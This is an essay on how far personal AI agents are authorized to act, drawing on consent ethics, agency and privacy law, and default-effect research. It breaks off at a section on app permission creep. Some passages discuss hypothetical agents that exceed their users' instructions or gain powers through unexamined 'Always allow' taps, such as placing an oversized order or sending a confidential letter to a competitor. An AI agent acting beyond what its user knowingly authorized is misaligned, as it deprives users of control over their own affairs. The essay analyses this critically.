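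Ichikawa objects that the principle confuses whether someone consented with whether others have made sure of it. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether he understood. On Dougherty's view, the patient hasn't yet consented. If the doctor then studies how the patient speaks and becomes confident that he meant it, the patient has now consented, although he has done nothing more. Ichikawa finds this strange. He thinks the patient either consented or didn't at the start, and that a doctor who proceeds without checking is careless, which is a different wrong from proceeding without consent.

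The objection matters more for an agent with a long memory than for a doctor. An agent that has read a year of someone's email has a lot of evidence about what she probably meant in August. If evidence determines the scope of her consent, the agent could widen its own authority by studying her, without her doing anything new. Ichikawa's account avoids this because the agent's research can make it surer of what she permitted but can't expand what she permitted.

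Woodard has a more practical worry that two people who disagree about the scope of a consent will also disagree about which evidence counts. A company can avoid much of this disagreement by stating the scope on the approval card. The scope can be wide. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient may authorize a doctor to make every treatment decision, as long as the patient understands and intends this.

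### Whether consent expires

Under the first part of Dougherty's principle, consent lasts until the person revokes it, so permission given with a tap in August is still valid the following March. The rest of the principle limits this, because it depends on the evidence at the time of each action. By January, for example, an agent that could read the user's calendar had every reason to know that her Lisbon trip was over, so her request had plausibly stopped covering the daily fare checks, even though she never cancelled it.

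Revoking consent can be simpler than giving it. Dougherty argues, and Ichikawa agrees, that a person can withdraw consent even if the other party doesn't realize she has done so. If a user writes "stop touching my calendar" and the agent misreads the message, it no longer has her consent to move meetings, whatever the settings menu shows. The tester who disconnected her inbox from Instinct had withdrawn her consent before the unwanted summary arrived.

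But people can revoke only the permissions they remember giving. Ethicists who write about medicine and sex often describe consent as ongoing, meaning that a person can withdraw it at any point. This works for a patient who is awake during a procedure, because she can feel what the doctor is doing and tell him to stop. A personal agent acts while its user is asleep or at work. The user has the same right to stop it, but she may not notice anything that would prompt her to do so.

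Medical researchers face a related problem with stored blood and tissue, which may be useful for studies that nobody has planned yet. Some collections ask donors for broad consent at the start. **Dynamic consent** instead lets donors use an online account to see how researchers are using their samples, answer new requests and change earlier answers. A permission record with working switches would give an agent's user something similar. Neither system settles what to do about people who never log in. Researchers can leave those donors out of a new study or rely on the consent they gave years earlier, but only the first option treats the new use as needing new consent.

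### A valid tap and an authorization

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is **autonomous authorization**, in which a person understands what she is authorizing well enough, is largely free of control by others, and intentionally gives someone else the authority to go ahead. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, whether or not it meets those conditions.

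In one example, Carol, a nineteen-year-old, decides after long thought to give a kidney to her twin sister. Her decision is fully autonomous, but in her state nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. Legally valid consent without an autonomous decision is probably more common. Some hospital staff say "consenting the patient" to mean getting a signature on a form.

An "Always allow" tap is valid in the institutional sense as soon as the software records it. Whether it was an authorization depends on what the user understood. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person who authorizes something knowingly takes on some responsibility for what follows. Someone who merely goes along with a proposal doesn't, and they compare her to a child who submits to a school principal's punishment. The woman on the train accepted a suggestion about one call. She probably didn't see herself as taking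 responsibility for every meeting the agent would move that winter.

A mismatch between the two kinds of consent can also work against the user. She might tell the agent, after careful thought, to accept every invitation from her sister, and find that a setting still blocks it. Like Carol, she would have made a real decision that the system doesn't recognize.

Companies have a fair reason to prefer the institutional sense of consent, since they can check a log but can't examine what a customer understood. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorization as the standard for clinical research and proposes a fair transaction instead. If the same idea applied to agents, a company that described a power plainly and made refusal easy could rely on a customer's tap even if she hadn't read the card. That seems reasonable for small powers. It wouldn't justify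 a card that names one call but grants control of a calendar, because the company hasn't dealt fairly with her.

### Why asking again and again can fail

Privacy scholars have long argued that asking people more often does little to fix doubtful consent. Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. American companies often post a notice and treat customers who do nothing as having agreed, although in his view inaction doesn't show consent. European law requires an affirmative act, which he considers better but unworkable at scale, because thousands of organizations handle each person's data and people who receive endless requests approve them to make them go away.

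Plenty of evidence shows that people don't read what they accept. In an experiment that Levinson and Pozen cite, 98% of people who signed up for an invented social network didn't notice that they were signing over their firstborn children as payment. Offering more detailed choices doesn't necessarily help. Solove describes a study in which people who had more privacy options regretted their choices more and were less satisfied with them.

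He is also wary of asking less often by making each consent broader. American law once required video providers to get a customer's consent each time they disclosed what she had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed blanket consent for up to two years. The law professor William McGeveran objected that people deciding whether to share one video tend to think about that video, while blanket consent can expose others they would have kept private. An "Always allow" button similarly reduces the number of requests but can permit actions the user would have refused if asked about each one.

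In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog argue that consent is most likely to be valid when the choice is infrequent, the possible harm is easy to picture and the person has a reason to take the choice seriously. An agent's request to spend $400 largely meets the last two conditions, but its fifth request of the day to move a meeting meets none of the three well.

Solove would keep consent, because people should have some freedom to make choices that others think unwise. He proposes treating most consent as "murky", so that it gives a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, be loyal and avoid unreasonable risks. If the tap in August counted as murky consent, the agent might be allowed to reschedule routine calls but have to ask about anything unusual.

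In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, Elvy (2024) replies that Solove gives up too early on improving consent itself. Some American courts already separate better online agreements from worse ones. In a 2015 case about Gogo, the court asked whether the customer knew she was entering into more than a purchase, whether the terms were easy to find, whether the button's design played them down, and whether the company drew attention to terms that changed her usual rights. OpenAI's request to reconnect SharePoint "for better syncing" would do badly on a test like this.

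Solove's argument about scale is much stronger against asking users to approve every action than against occasionally asking whether a standing permission should continue. He is worried about thousands of organizations, whereas the calendar user has one agent with twelve standing permissions. Reviewing each permission once a year would mean only twelve questions, but a busy agent that needed approval for every action could ask that many in a morning. An occasional review might even suit his view, in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), that people should weigh privacy costs together, because the user would see the permissions to read and send email side by side.

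### "She would have agreed"

A company might concede that the user never consented to automatic replies but claim that she would have agreed if asked. This is a claim of **hypothetical consent**, and it may well be true, because she kept the agent, seems content with it, and saves time with the replies.

Simmons denies that this is consent. He distinguishes giving consent from approving of something, and from behaving in a way that shows one would consent if asked. When the user typed her supermarket password to finish one order, she may have shown that she would agree to later orders, but she hadn't agreed to them. Similarly, a neighbour who would gladly lend his ladder can still complain if someone takes it without asking.

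The prediction of whether the user would have agreed also depends on the wording of the imagined question. She might well let the agent "handle routine invitations" but would probably not let it "decline your biggest client's invitation because of a remark you once made about Fridays". Both phrases describe permissions in her record, and a company that chooses the wording afterward can usually find one she would have accepted. The company also has a reason to conclude that she would have agreed, since a more active agent is easier to sell.

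Hypothetical consent is most persuasive when nobody can ask the person concerned. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want them to save her life. An agent might face a much milder version of this if an airline cancelled its user's flight at three in the morning and the next plane had one seat left. Holding that seat while she slept could be reasonable, particularly if she could release it for free. An invitation to lunch next Thursday is less urgent, so the agent can wait and ask her about it in the morning. It can also ask then whether to hold a seat the next time a flight is cancelled, and follow her answer instead of guessing.

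## Working out what the law treats as authorized

A shop that has filled an agent's order will want to know whether the user has to pay, whatever she intended when she tapped a button. Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, looks mainly at what she did and what others could reasonably conclude from it. American courts often follow the third Restatement of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which a **principal** and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control.

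### Eight months of unchallenged orders

Suppose that in January the owner of a pottery studio asks her assistant, Tom, to reorder white clay whenever it runs low. In March he starts adding glazes to the orders. She sees the invoices, about $200 a month, and pays them without comment. In September the supplier offers a discount, and Tom orders a year's worth of clay and glazes for $2,400 without asking her.

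Tom has **express authority** to buy clay because his principal told him to. He also has **implied authority** for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, 2025). Both are forms of **actual authority**, which depends on what the agent could reasonably believe his principal wanted when he acted.

The owner's silence matters because, under a Restatement comment that DeMott quotes in *Ratification*, it is relevant whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and acquiesced in them. The owner knew about the glazes and kept paying for them, so Tom probably has actual authority to buy them by now, although she never told him he could. The calendar agent came to move meetings in much the same way.

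The September order is harder to justify because it has to resemble the earlier ones. Open Casebook describes an assistant who is given five dollars to fetch a coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine, probably without authority. Tom's order is less absurd, since the studio will use the clay eventually, but it costs twelve times the usual amount, and he could easily have asked. A court might go either way, and would probably ask whether she had ever told him to look out for discounts.

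Long practice doesn't necessarily authorize a new kind of act, but one clear request can. In a 2009 Nebraska case that Open Casebook reprints, a son had signed his elderly mother's medical papers for ten years. When she entered a nursing home, he also signed an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The state's supreme court held that he had authority to sign the required admission papers but not the optional agreement. In a 2014 federal case from Pennsylvania, a blind man told a nurse that his wife should sign for him, and he stayed in the room while she signed a similar arbitration agreement. The court held that she had express authority to sign it.

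If Tom had actual authority, the contract binds both the owner and the supplier, and Tom has done nothing wrong. If he didn't, the supplier can still argue that he had **apparent authority**, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, provided the belief can be traced to something the principal did. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, apparent authority can never arise solely from the agent's own acts, so Tom's assurance that he may spend $2,400 isn't enough. Eight months of paid invoices help the supplier considerably. Silence can help too if a reasonable person would have objected to the inference others would draw from it, a Restatement rule that a Texas court quoted in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*.

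DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases that illustrate how far apparent authority reaches. In one, a seller delivered scrap railcars to a man whose email address carried a company's domain name. His check for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that otherwise any employee with a company address, "down to the night watchman", could bind the company to a large contract. In the other, the Edison record company had told its agent to offer singers payment only on certain conditions. He promised them unconditional fees, which were standard in the trade, and the court held the company to his promise.

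A private limit of $300 per order might therefore not protect the studio owner if potters normally order in bulk and the supplier never heard of the limit. She would have to pay, but she could then claim against Tom, who has a duty to stay within his actual authority. Even telling Tom to stop ordering wouldn't fully protect her, because his apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe he is authorized. A user who disconnects a personal agent may similarly have to tell the shops it dealt with that it is no longer authorized.

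The owner can also approve the order afterward, which is called **ratification**. The law then treats the order as though Tom had been authorized from the start, provided she knew the material facts when she approved it. She hasn't ratified the order if the boxes arrive while she is abroad and she hasn't seen the invoice, but she probably has once she reads the invoice and starts using the clay. According to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a principal can't take the benefits of a transaction without its burdens.

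She might also read the invoice and do nothing. In DeMott's view, silence alone doesn't show consent, even from a principal who knows all the facts, but it can if past dealings have taught the supplier to read it as approval. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* is stricter and requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. The answer may depend on which court hears the case. If the supplier can't establish authority or ratification, the owner usually owes nothing and the supplier has to pursue Tom, unless she knew of the supplier's mistaken belief and carelessly let it rely on Tom.

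The knowledge requirement could cause problems for users of personal agents. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a telemarketing case in which a company was not liable because it didn't know of the violation and had no information that should have led it to investigate. A user who never opens her agent's activity record may not know about an order, but a supplier could argue that the record, or at least her card statement, should have led her to check.

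### When the assistant is software

If the studio owner uses a personal AI agent instead of Tom, most of these doctrines apply only by analogy, because an agent in the Restatement's sense must be a person and an AI system isn't one. DeMott compares a computer program to a typewriter or fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the consequences fall on its user, as they would with any other tool.

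Treating an AI agent as a mere tool can be harsher on the user than ordinary agency law. She could argue that Tom exceeded his authority and that the supplier should have realized it, but she can't argue this about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. On a strict reading, she might have to pay for the espresso machine.

American legislation also treats software as a tool. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did, a rule Massachusetts has enacted in *Section 14*.

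One of UETA's official examples resembles the pottery studio case. A business programs its computer to reorder goods when inventory information falls within "particular parameters", and the computer sends a purchase order in the business's name. The law attributes that order to the business. But someone chose those parameters, whereas a user whose agent gained its powers gradually may never have chosen any. The drafters foresaw part of this difficulty, commenting that artificial intelligence might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

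UETA offers limited help with mistakes. A person who types the wrong quantity into a shop's automated system can sometimes cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and have received no benefit from them. This rule doesn't cover an error made by her own agent, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which can help her if the supplier had reason to know something was wrong. An order twelve times the usual size might be enough to make the supplier check. The unusual size would also weaken the supplier's claim that Tom had apparent authority, so the two approaches may lead to more similar results in practice than the comparison with a typewriter suggests.

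Proving what the user allowed can also be difficult. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. If an agent sends email from the user's own address, the message appears to come from the user, so the recipient has no obvious reason to ask about the agent's authority.

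### Who answers for the agent's actions

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns Perplexity's browser, which has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. According to JOLT Digest, a lower court had stopped this in March, holding that a customer's consent didn't replace Amazon's own permission.

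The appeals court lifted that order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore held that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including lawsuits over harm.

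The ruling also depends on how the product works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the user's browser sent the requests and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Gemini Spark and OpenAI's dots can run on their makers' cloud computers, so a court might decide that Google or OpenAI is the one accessing a website. The decision doesn't necessarily protect users either. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks where it leaves them, since Amazon can still regulate their access through its terms of service.

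In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a compromise between users and websites. A website would have to admit an agent that met certified standards, including explicit authorization by the user and a way to revoke it, but could refuse other agents. Under such a rule, a website might stop admitting an agent whose user couldn't show what she had authorized.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend against a claim of harm by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to users as well as companies. If the calendar agent sent a client's confidential letter to a competitor, its user couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

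But she isn't automatically liable under the law. She could argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the company was partly at fault, and the company could say the same about her. Vogel reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

The user may also find it harder to recover her losses than Tom's employer would. Tom owes his employer loyalty and obedience, and his employer can sue him, but software has no legal duties and no money. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape an AI agent's behavior, which makes the AI agent hard to fit into a relationship between one principal and one agent. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, will work well on systems whose decisions are fast and hard to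 interpret. A user who has to pay for an unwanted order may therefore need a claim against the company that made the agent, and the company will probably argue that she authorized the order when she earlier tapped "Always allow".

### Where silence fails as consent

European data protection law is much stricter about silence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under the regulation's introductory text, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of her data unlawful.

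The EU's Court of Justice applied these requirements in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran an online prize draw in Germany. The entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place cookies on entrants' devices and track their browsing for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because nobody could tell whether an entrant had read the accompanying text. Pressing the button to enter the draw wasn't consent to the cookies either, because consent has to be specific. The court also required the company to tell people how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them.

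Tapping "Always allow" is at least an affirmative act, but a company would struggle to show that a person who tapped it for one call gave specific and informed consent to further uses of their data.

The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent in some cases, such as when the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or for legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh. A company might rely on its contract to read a user's calendar when she has asked for a morning summary. An agent that reads email is likely to come across health information, which has stricter rules that usually require explicit consent or a narrow exception. If the company's claim of consent fails, it needs another ground and must tell the user which one it relies on.

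German contract law can also bind someone who knowingly lets another person act as her representative, if an outsider relies on this in good faith, so the difference isn't simply between American and European law. Suppose the studio owner lives in Munich and watches her agent reorder clay for eight months without objecting. A court might well hold that she owes the supplier for the next ordinary delivery, because the supplier could judge her wishes only by her conduct. But her silence wouldn't count as consent if the agent's maker, which designed the screen and could have asked her, had relied on a pre-ticked box to use her personal data for advertising.

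## Estimating how much retained authority is inertia

A court can decide the legal effect of a user's silence without finding out why she was silent. She may have left a permission in place because she wants it or because she never got round to changing it, and she might not know which. Researchers can still estimate how common each reason is across a large group. They have studied this since the 1980s, mostly in pensions, insurance and organ donation.

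The **default effect** is people's tendency to keep the option that applies if they do nothing, even when changing it takes only a phone call or a click.

### Why people keep what they have

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three causes of default effects: ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease matters because keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it means finding the setting and working out what it does. With an agent, the effort can continue after the change. A ChatGPT user who switches from "Allow low-risk actions" to "Always ask" spends a minute in the settings and then has to answer prompts for as long as she uses the product.

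Endorsement means people read a default as advice. A new user knows little about which powers are safe to grant, so she may well assume that the company picked a sensible setting, especially if it describes the actions as low-risk. That assumption is often reasonable, but the company also benefits from an agent that does more.

Endowment means people judge changes against what they already have, and a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them. When the calendar agent first became able to answer invitations, the user could have said no without losing anything she was used to. Six months later, withdrawing that permission means going back to answering them herself.

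The table gives the cause most likely to keep each kind of agent permission in place. These are inferences from how the settings work, and more than one cause usually applies.

| How the permission arose | Likely main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide default | Advice | The company chose it and calls the actions low-risk |
| Bundle in one connector | Effort | Dropping one power may mean disconnecting the whole service |
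| "Always allow" tap | Effort | Undoing it brings the prompts back |
| Schedule | Reference point | The user has come to expect the result |
| Saved login | Effort | She has to remember it and find where to delete it |
| Product update | Advice, later reference point | It looks like an improvement, then becomes part of her routine |
| Remembered remark | Effort | No settings menu lists it as a permission |

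Jachimowicz and colleagues compared studies of defaults and found stronger effects where the default worked through endorsement (people take it as a recommendation) or endowment (people treat it as something they already have). They don't list ease among the factors that made defaults stronger. Effort may still matter, because many experiments put every option one click away and so barely test it. But the finding suggests that a company can't remove a default's influence just by making the setting easy to turn off, since a user who takes the setting as advice has no reason to look for the switch.

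*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. It pooled four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, with four pilot studies. Someone setting up an agent usually wants to get on with the task she installed it for, so her choices on a set-up screen are poor evidence of her considered view.

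### What the main studies found

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Participants chose an option more often when it was presented as the existing arrangement. Faculty members showed the same tendency when choosing their own health plans and pensions. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes a repeat of four of the scenarios with two groups of Americans, one of 311 people and one of 316. The bias appeared clearly in three scenarios, which concerned a budget, an investment portfolio and a choice of college jobs, but not in a fourth about the colour of a car. Switching options in an imaginary decision takes no paperwork, so effort can't explain much of the bias in these scenarios.

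Pensions provide the best real-world evidence. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees who joined an American company before and after it began enrolling new staff in its 401(k) retirement plan unless they opted out. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in this study and later ones, such a change could raise participation among new hires by more than fifty percentage points. At first, about three-quarters of those enrolled this way kept both the contribution rate and the investments that the employer had picked. This second finding may be more relevant to agents, because many employees presumably did want to save, but it is unlikely that so many wanted the same rate and the same funds. Similarly, a user who wants help with her calendar can end up giving an agent whatever permissions the company attached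 to that feature.

The most famous study of defaults, published by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in 2003, compared European countries where people must sign up as organ donors with countries where everyone is a donor unless they object. Between 4% and 28% of people were registered in the sign-up countries, compared with between 86% and almost 100% in the others. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that well-known writers misread the chart of these results, and quotes Dan Ariely describing it as the percentage of people "willing to donate". In the opt-out countries the figure counts everybody who hasn't objected, including people who have never thought about it. A company would make the same mistake if it reported that 95% of its users had chosen a permission when they had only left it on.

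Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Families may object, and some doctors are reluctant to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospitals that recover and transplant organs. The gap between having a permission and using it is probably smaller for an agent, because it can use a default permission as soon as a task calls for it, without a relative or doctor having to agree.

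### Active choice as a benchmark

To find out how many people keep an option through inertia, researchers need to know how many would have picked it with no default. **Active choice** is a design in which no option applies until the person picks one. Carroll and colleagues found a large American financial company that had used a design very close to this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had thirty days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k). Only about 5% didn't return it, and the only consequence for them was staying out of the plan. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the human resources department sent reminders.

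The company then moved to a telephone system, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called. Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69% of the 1997 hires had enrolled, against 41% of the 1998 hires. The 28-point gap shrank to 17 after two years and to 5 after three and a half, as more of the 1998 hires called to enroll.

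Carroll and colleagues found little sign that the deadline made employees choose carelessly, which would have made active choice a bad benchmark. The savings rates that employees picked in their first weeks were similar on average to those that comparable employees reached in their own time, up to thirty months later. The form seems mainly to have made people decide sooner. However, the company replaced paper with a telephone system on the same day, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The company also made the plan more attractive in several ways, so the true effect of the form may have been larger than 28 points.

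Active choice also has drawbacks. When Virginia asked residents whether they wanted to be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. In Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model, active choice works better when people want very different things and tend to put decisions off. A default works better when most people want the same thing or know too little to choose well. Both situations arise with an agent's permissions. People differ a great deal in whether they want software to answer their invitations, but few could say how long an agent should store a login cookie.

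### How large the effect is after scrutiny

Jachimowicz and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis that pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two.

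Published averages can be too high because researchers and journals prefer positive results (**publication bias**). Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of "nudges", which are changes in how choices are presented, and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a correction for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this group undecided. When they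 used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for the group was 0.23.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that both averages are meaningless because they combine such different things. In *Rejoinder*, their reply on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that this variation is an important issue. They had already allowed in their original letter that some nudges might work.

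Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains how the corrected average can be close to zero when 91% of the observed effects are positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of all true effects must be negative, so the correction implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the data would fit equally well if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Among effects in the expected direction, the two corrected models imply an average of 0.26 or 0.44. The largest effect in the collection came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions, so it has little relevance to the design of a settings menu.

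More recent work is also discouraging about nudges in general. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarizes a review of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction. The reviewers rated most of the meta-analyses as poor and couldn't identify when nudges work. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for climate-related behaviour. Data Colada discusses a comparison in which nudges had an average effect of 8.7% in academic publications but 1.4% in government trials. That comparison is weak evidence about defaults, because its main analysis left out trials that changed them.

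These disputes cast doubt on any general figure, including the 27 points, but little on the pension results, which come from employers' records on whole groups of staff. The pension results have a different problem, because the effect they measure fades over time.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) covers nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compares 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year in the way earlier research suggested gives an increase in savings of 2.6% of income. Following people for longer and counting their withdrawals lowers that estimate by 77%, to 0.6% of income.

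Some of the shrinkage comes from people changing jobs and cashing out their accounts, which has no close parallel in agents. But two other causes could well apply to agents. Employees who weren't enrolled automatically caught up on their own, as they had at the company Carroll and colleagues studied. And many people refused the yearly increases. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but in 21 companies Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

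In this research, the yearly contribution increase most resembles an agent whose powers widen with each update, so it is encouraging that most people turned it down. They may have done so because they noticed it. By contrast, 63% of customers of Vanguard, a large pension administrator, accepted the increase, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the increase dates may have been more conspicuous to employees in their own sample. A higher contribution also lowers the next pay cheque. Users have less reason to notice and refuse when an agent gains the power to answer invitations, because the change doesn't affect their pay.

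### Calculating the gap

The default effect in these studies is usually the difference between having an option on by default and having it off. That isn't the same as inertia, because some people would have chosen the option anyway and the off setting holds some of them back too. A better estimate compares the default with active choice:

*inertia gap = share who have the permission when it is on by default − share who choose it under active choice*

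Pension figures illustrate the estimate. In Carroll and colleagues' company, 69% joined under active choice and 41% when they had to call to enrol. The company didn't use automatic enrolment, so the rate under that system has to be estimated from other companies. If automatic enrolment had added fifty points to the 41%, as it did at some companies, 91% would have joined. That is 22 points more than under active choice, so about 24% of those enrolled (22 out of 91) would be in the plan through inertia.

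But this result depends heavily on the borrowed figure. If automatic enrolment had added only the 27 percentage points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found on average, 68% would have joined, and the gap would disappear. A useful estimate therefore requires measuring both shares among the same kind of people.

In an online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to it, compared with 79% when there was no default and 42% when the default was not to donate. The inertia gap for the "on" setting, measured against having no default, was 3 points, while the usual default effect, measured between the two defaults, was 40. Almost everyone who was a donor by default would have said yes anyway, but the "off" setting held back many willing people. The estimate is rough because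 the sample was small. If the three groups were equal in size, a true inertia gap of up to about 18 points would be consistent with the result.

An "on" default can therefore be popular, but a company can't assume that it is. If 24% of the people with a permission hold it through inertia, we also can't tell from the calculation whether the calendar user is one of them. Some people react against a default, as in the two negative studies, so the gap can understate how many people the default has moved in one direction.

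### An experiment with agents

None of the studies described so far tested an AI agent, but agent makers could run a suitable experiment quite easily. To study the power to answer invitations, for example, a company could randomly assign new users to three groups. In the first group, the power is on, with a notice and a switch to turn it off. In the second, it is off. In the third, users must answer the question "Should the agent answer invitations without asking you?" by pressing one of two equally prominent buttons before they finish connecting the calendar. Users who say no would still have the other calendar features.

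After three months, the company would count how many people in each group have the permission. About 1,250 users per group would be enough, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a difference between 75% and 70% most of the time. The company should count again after a year, because the pension gap changed so much over time. It should also ask a sample of users what their agent is allowed to do, since users who don't know they have a permission can't be keeping it on purpose.

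The company can't learn much from new users about permissions that other people have held for a year, since experience may have changed those people's minds. To study long-held permissions, it could pick existing users at random and require them to choose whether to keep or drop the permission, as some subscription services have had to do with renewals. The share who drop it would be a fairly direct estimate of how much long-held authority is inertia. Phone permission settings already offer some evidence of this kind.

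OpenAI may have part of an answer in its records, because it changed the default for dots in large organizations from off to on. It could compare how many organizations were using dots under each default, although the product's growing reputation would explain some of the difference. Even without that problem, the comparison would measure the default effect and not the inertia gap, because it would not show how many organizations would use dots if they had to choose.

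### When keeping a default is reasonable

Inertia can be sensible. If a wrong calendar entry takes a minute to fix and reviewing the settings takes ten, the user may be right not to review them. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Choukhmane in which ordinary costs explain much of what employees do about pensions. A new employee who may leave before she is entitled to keep her employer's contributions gains little by joining at once. With this and a $250 cost for making a change, the model reproduces the behavior of both employees who don't join quickly and those who don't opt out.

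Some passivity is harder to defend. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that many employees stay out of a pension plan even when joining would bring them a large gain at no risk. But the inertia gap shouldn't be read as a count of mistakes, because it estimates how many people have a power they wouldn't have picked if made to choose, and many of them may be better off with it.

The objection is weaker for permissions that the user doesn't know about, because she can't judge that a setting isn't worth changing unless she knows that it exists and roughly what it allows. The calendar user could make that judgement about the morning summary, which she set up herself and sees every day, but not about the power to answer invitations if an update added it and nobody told her. She may later notice the replies in her calendar and decide that she likes it, but until then the fact that she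 kept it is no evidence of what she wants.

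## What mobile app permissions show about creep

Smartphone users had the calendar user's problem long before personal agents existed. They installed an app for one purpose, and over the years it gained access to their contacts, messages or location. **Permission creep** is the growth of software's permissions beyond what its user decided on or its task needs. Researchers can measure it on Android phones because every Android app contains a file listing the permissions it requests, and they have compared these lists across millions of apps.

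### Where each design put the question

Until 2015, Android showed users a list of an app's permissions just before installation, and they had to accept all of them or cancel. If a later version requested another "dangerous" permission, Android's term for one that gives access to private data or can cost the user money, the update didn't install until the user approved it. Users who refused had to stay on the old version.

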